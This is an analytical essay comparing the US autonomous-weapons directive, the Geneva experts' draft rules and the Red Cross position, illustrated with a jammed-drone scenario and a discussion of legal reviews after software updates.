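The 2012 version of the directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting and attacking, after losing communications, any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 version omits this rule. The omission has a limited effect, because a weapon that started choosing its own targets after losing its link would no longer be semi-autonomous and would normally need senior review. With that approval, US policy would allow it to do so.

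The current rule is more general. A weapon must complete its attack within limits, including time and area, that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator, which means a jammed drone must stop because it cannot get instructions.

However, that duty begins only when the weapon cannot stay within its limits. A drone that has lost its link but can still determine its position and the time may be able to stay within its limits, and the directive does not then forbid it to attack. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, but adds that designers don't have to reduce risk as far as possible by "never engaging targets".

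### What the Geneva text requires

Diplomats first held expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the present group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's December 2025 draft rules would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the use of others. The draft was provisional, and no part of it would count as agreed until states had agreed to all of it. The group adopted its final report nine months later.

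The prohibitions apply to weapons that no army could use lawfully, for example because it cannot direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects. Existing law already forbids such weapons. The prohibitions would also rule out very few designs, because even a crude drone that attacks every vehicle it finds might be lawful in a desert where all the vehicles are enemy tanks.

For other weapons, the central phrase in the draft under discussion in March 2026 is "context appropriate human judgment and control", as quoted by ThePrint. It combines "judgment", the word in the US directive, with "control", which supporters of a treaty prefer. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the final report covers human control before and during use. He objects that it gives no responsibility to the companies that build these systems.

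The experts' text also calls for limits on the kinds of target a weapon may attack and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are the easiest parts of the text to build into a control architecture, because engineers can turn them into a list of target types, a time limit, a boundary on a map and a maximum number of attacks, all of which a checker separate from the targeting software can enforce. The US directive also refers to time and area, but ties them to the commander's intentions and sets no maximum for either. Neither document gives figures for time or area.

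One dispute was over whether states would have to take the practical measures in Box IV of the draft. The draft introduced them as steps for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, Stop Killer Robots asked the experts to delete those words so that the measures could become obligations themselves. Making the measures binding could matter more than the prohibitions, because they would then apply to weapons that are lawful in some places and dangerous in others.

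### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. States instead told the expert group to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, a legal news site. The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block a treaty mandate that most others wanted.

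Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. By the middle of the conference its count had reached 98, but this included states that were merely open to negotiating a binding agreement, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters of a binding protocol. Supporters argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, and that new rules must close the accountability gaps that arise when software selects a target. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds a more political reason, that the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits suggests the department is unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards by choice.

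The United States prefers voluntary norms and considers existing law sufficient. This position has some merit, since the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and governments can revise voluntary rules as the technology changes. But Trump's order to rewrite the directive in 90 days shows the drawback of voluntary rules, which is that a government can weaken them just as quickly.

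Russia also maintains that existing law covers autonomous weapons. It raised procedural objections at the conference and cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Zaporizhzhia strike partly supports Russia's claim about existing law, because a deliberate attack on a civilian petrol station is illegal whatever guides the drone. A treaty would have done little for the victims if Russia had refused to join it or ignored it. New rules would help more where existing law is vague, for example on how long a drone may search for targets unsupervised.

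Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". Campaigners considered it the lowest common denominator, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a collection of Swiss reports on the outcome. The mandate commits the United States and Russia to two more years of drafting, but not to accepting the result as law.

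### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said it regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, restricting the time, area and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and making sure a person can supervise them and intervene in time.

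These rules would settle several cases that the Geneva text leaves open. They would rule out the Ukrainian test near the front, in which the drones were set to attack anyone in an area. They would also rule out software that looks for propane tanks, because a propane tank is not military by nature. A drone that attacks only missile launchers could be allowed, as long as people kept it away from civilians and could intervene.

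The ban on targeting people would also spare software from having to recognise surrender and injury.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because every weapon is unpredictable to some degree. A well-tested classifier could pass if a known error rate is enough, but almost no system based on machine learning would pass if the commander must be able to explain each mistake in advance. Requiring a known error rate is more workable, provided the rate is measured in conditions like those of the attack.

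### One drone under both sets of rules

Suppose the US military approves a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers. On the day of the attack, a commander gives it a search area of five by five kilometres and a 40-minute limit. A second drone watches the area and shows no civilian vehicles. The attack drone takes off at 2.00, and at 2.20 a jammer cuts both drones' links to their operators. At 2.35 the attack drone's software classifies an object as a launcher.

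The drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive because the commander chose a type of target rather than a particular launcher. It is not being used for defense, so none of the exemptions applies.

| Duty | Rules that include it | When people must meet it | What is still possible at 2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior approval | US directive | Before development and fielding | Nothing |
| Legal review and realistic testing | US directive; existing law also requires most states to review new weapons | Before fielding, and again after relevant changes | Nothing |
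| Operator training | US directive | Before use | Nothing |
| Choice of target type, time and area | Both | Before launch, with changes while the link works | The drone can obey the old limits |
| Stopping or asking for instructions when it cannot stay within the limits | US directive | Designers must build this in | The drone can stop but cannot ask |
| Human control during use | Geneva text | While the link works | Only earlier settings have any effect |
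| Cancelling when the target proves to be civilian | Existing law of war | Until impact | No person can do it; the software can only if it notices |
| Investigating a suspected violation | Existing law of war | After the attack | People can do it later with whatever records survive |

If the drone attacks at 2.35, it may comply with the directive. Senior officials approved it, and it is inside its area with five minutes left. The Geneva text is less clear. A state could argue that control before launch was all that was appropriate in this context. Another could answer that control "during use" is meaningless if it ends whenever an enemy switches on a jammer. The Red Cross's requirement that a person be able to intervene in time would favour stopping.

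Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that after jamming, only decisions from before launch remain relevant to liability. Those decisions also go out of date. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the area at random, on average one every ten minutes. The chance that at least one has entered after t minutes without a view is

1 − e^(−t/10).

After 15 minutes the chance is 78 per cent. If the commander had told the drone to stop searching five minutes after losing its link, the chance would have been at most 39 per cent when the drone attacked. Not every vehicle would be in danger, but the commander took none of them into account. A limit on total flight time is less effective because it doesn't depend on when the drone last had contact.

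The designers could also let the drone finish an attack during jamming if an operator had already picked the launcher. If it had not received a target before the jamming began, it would have to return, so it could not start an attack unobserved. This is close to the rule the Pentagon dropped in 2023. An enemy who jammed early enough could still prevent the attack, because a person would have to choose the target first.

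If the jammer also blocks satellite navigation, the drone must stop before drift in its position estimate could carry it across the boundary. Testers must measure that drift before launch.

### Weapons reviews and software updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews when the military acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

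A legal review depends on technical evidence. To decide whether an army can direct a drone at military targets, lawyers need to know how often the drone mistakes a lorry for a launcher. They also need to know where the army will use it, because a review based on use in a desert does not cover use in a town.

A software update can make a review out of date, and even one that reduces errors overall may create new dangers. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless objects. The new version fixes 40 of those errors but adds ten, leaving 70. If all ten new errors are ambulances, an approval based on the old version is no reason to trust the new one.

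Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any change made after the first operational tests, to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. It also requires a new senior review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. Because a change in countermeasures can trigger a review, an enemy can make an approval obsolete without any change to the drone, perhaps just by using a new kind of decoy.

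The directive also requires that developers be able to reprogram weapons quickly to correct unwanted behaviour. This is hard to combine with thorough testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attacks go wrong, testers need 299 trials without a wrongful attack (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). At 20 trials a day, that takes 15 days. If developers release an update every week, the drone will have had two updates by the time testing ends.

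Simulation can shorten the wait, and the directive calls for automated tools wherever feasible. Developers can run thousands of recorded scenes through each new version overnight and compare its errors with those of the previous version. But simulations contain only the decoys and surroundings that someone thought to include, so field trials remain necessary after large changes.

The directive does not specify how large a change must be before the weapon needs a new senior review. A working group of officials can advise, but only when a service or agency asks it to. The organisation that wants the update is therefore often the first to decide whether the change is substantial, and it has an incentive to call the change minor.

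Reviewers could reduce that discretion by approving certain kinds of changes in advance. They might allow updates that add pictures of known launchers, provided the new version passes a fixed set of tests, but require a fresh review for any new target type. The launch station could then arm the drone only if its software version is on an approved list. That check would still work under jamming because it happens on the ground, and it would leave a record of who had approved the software.
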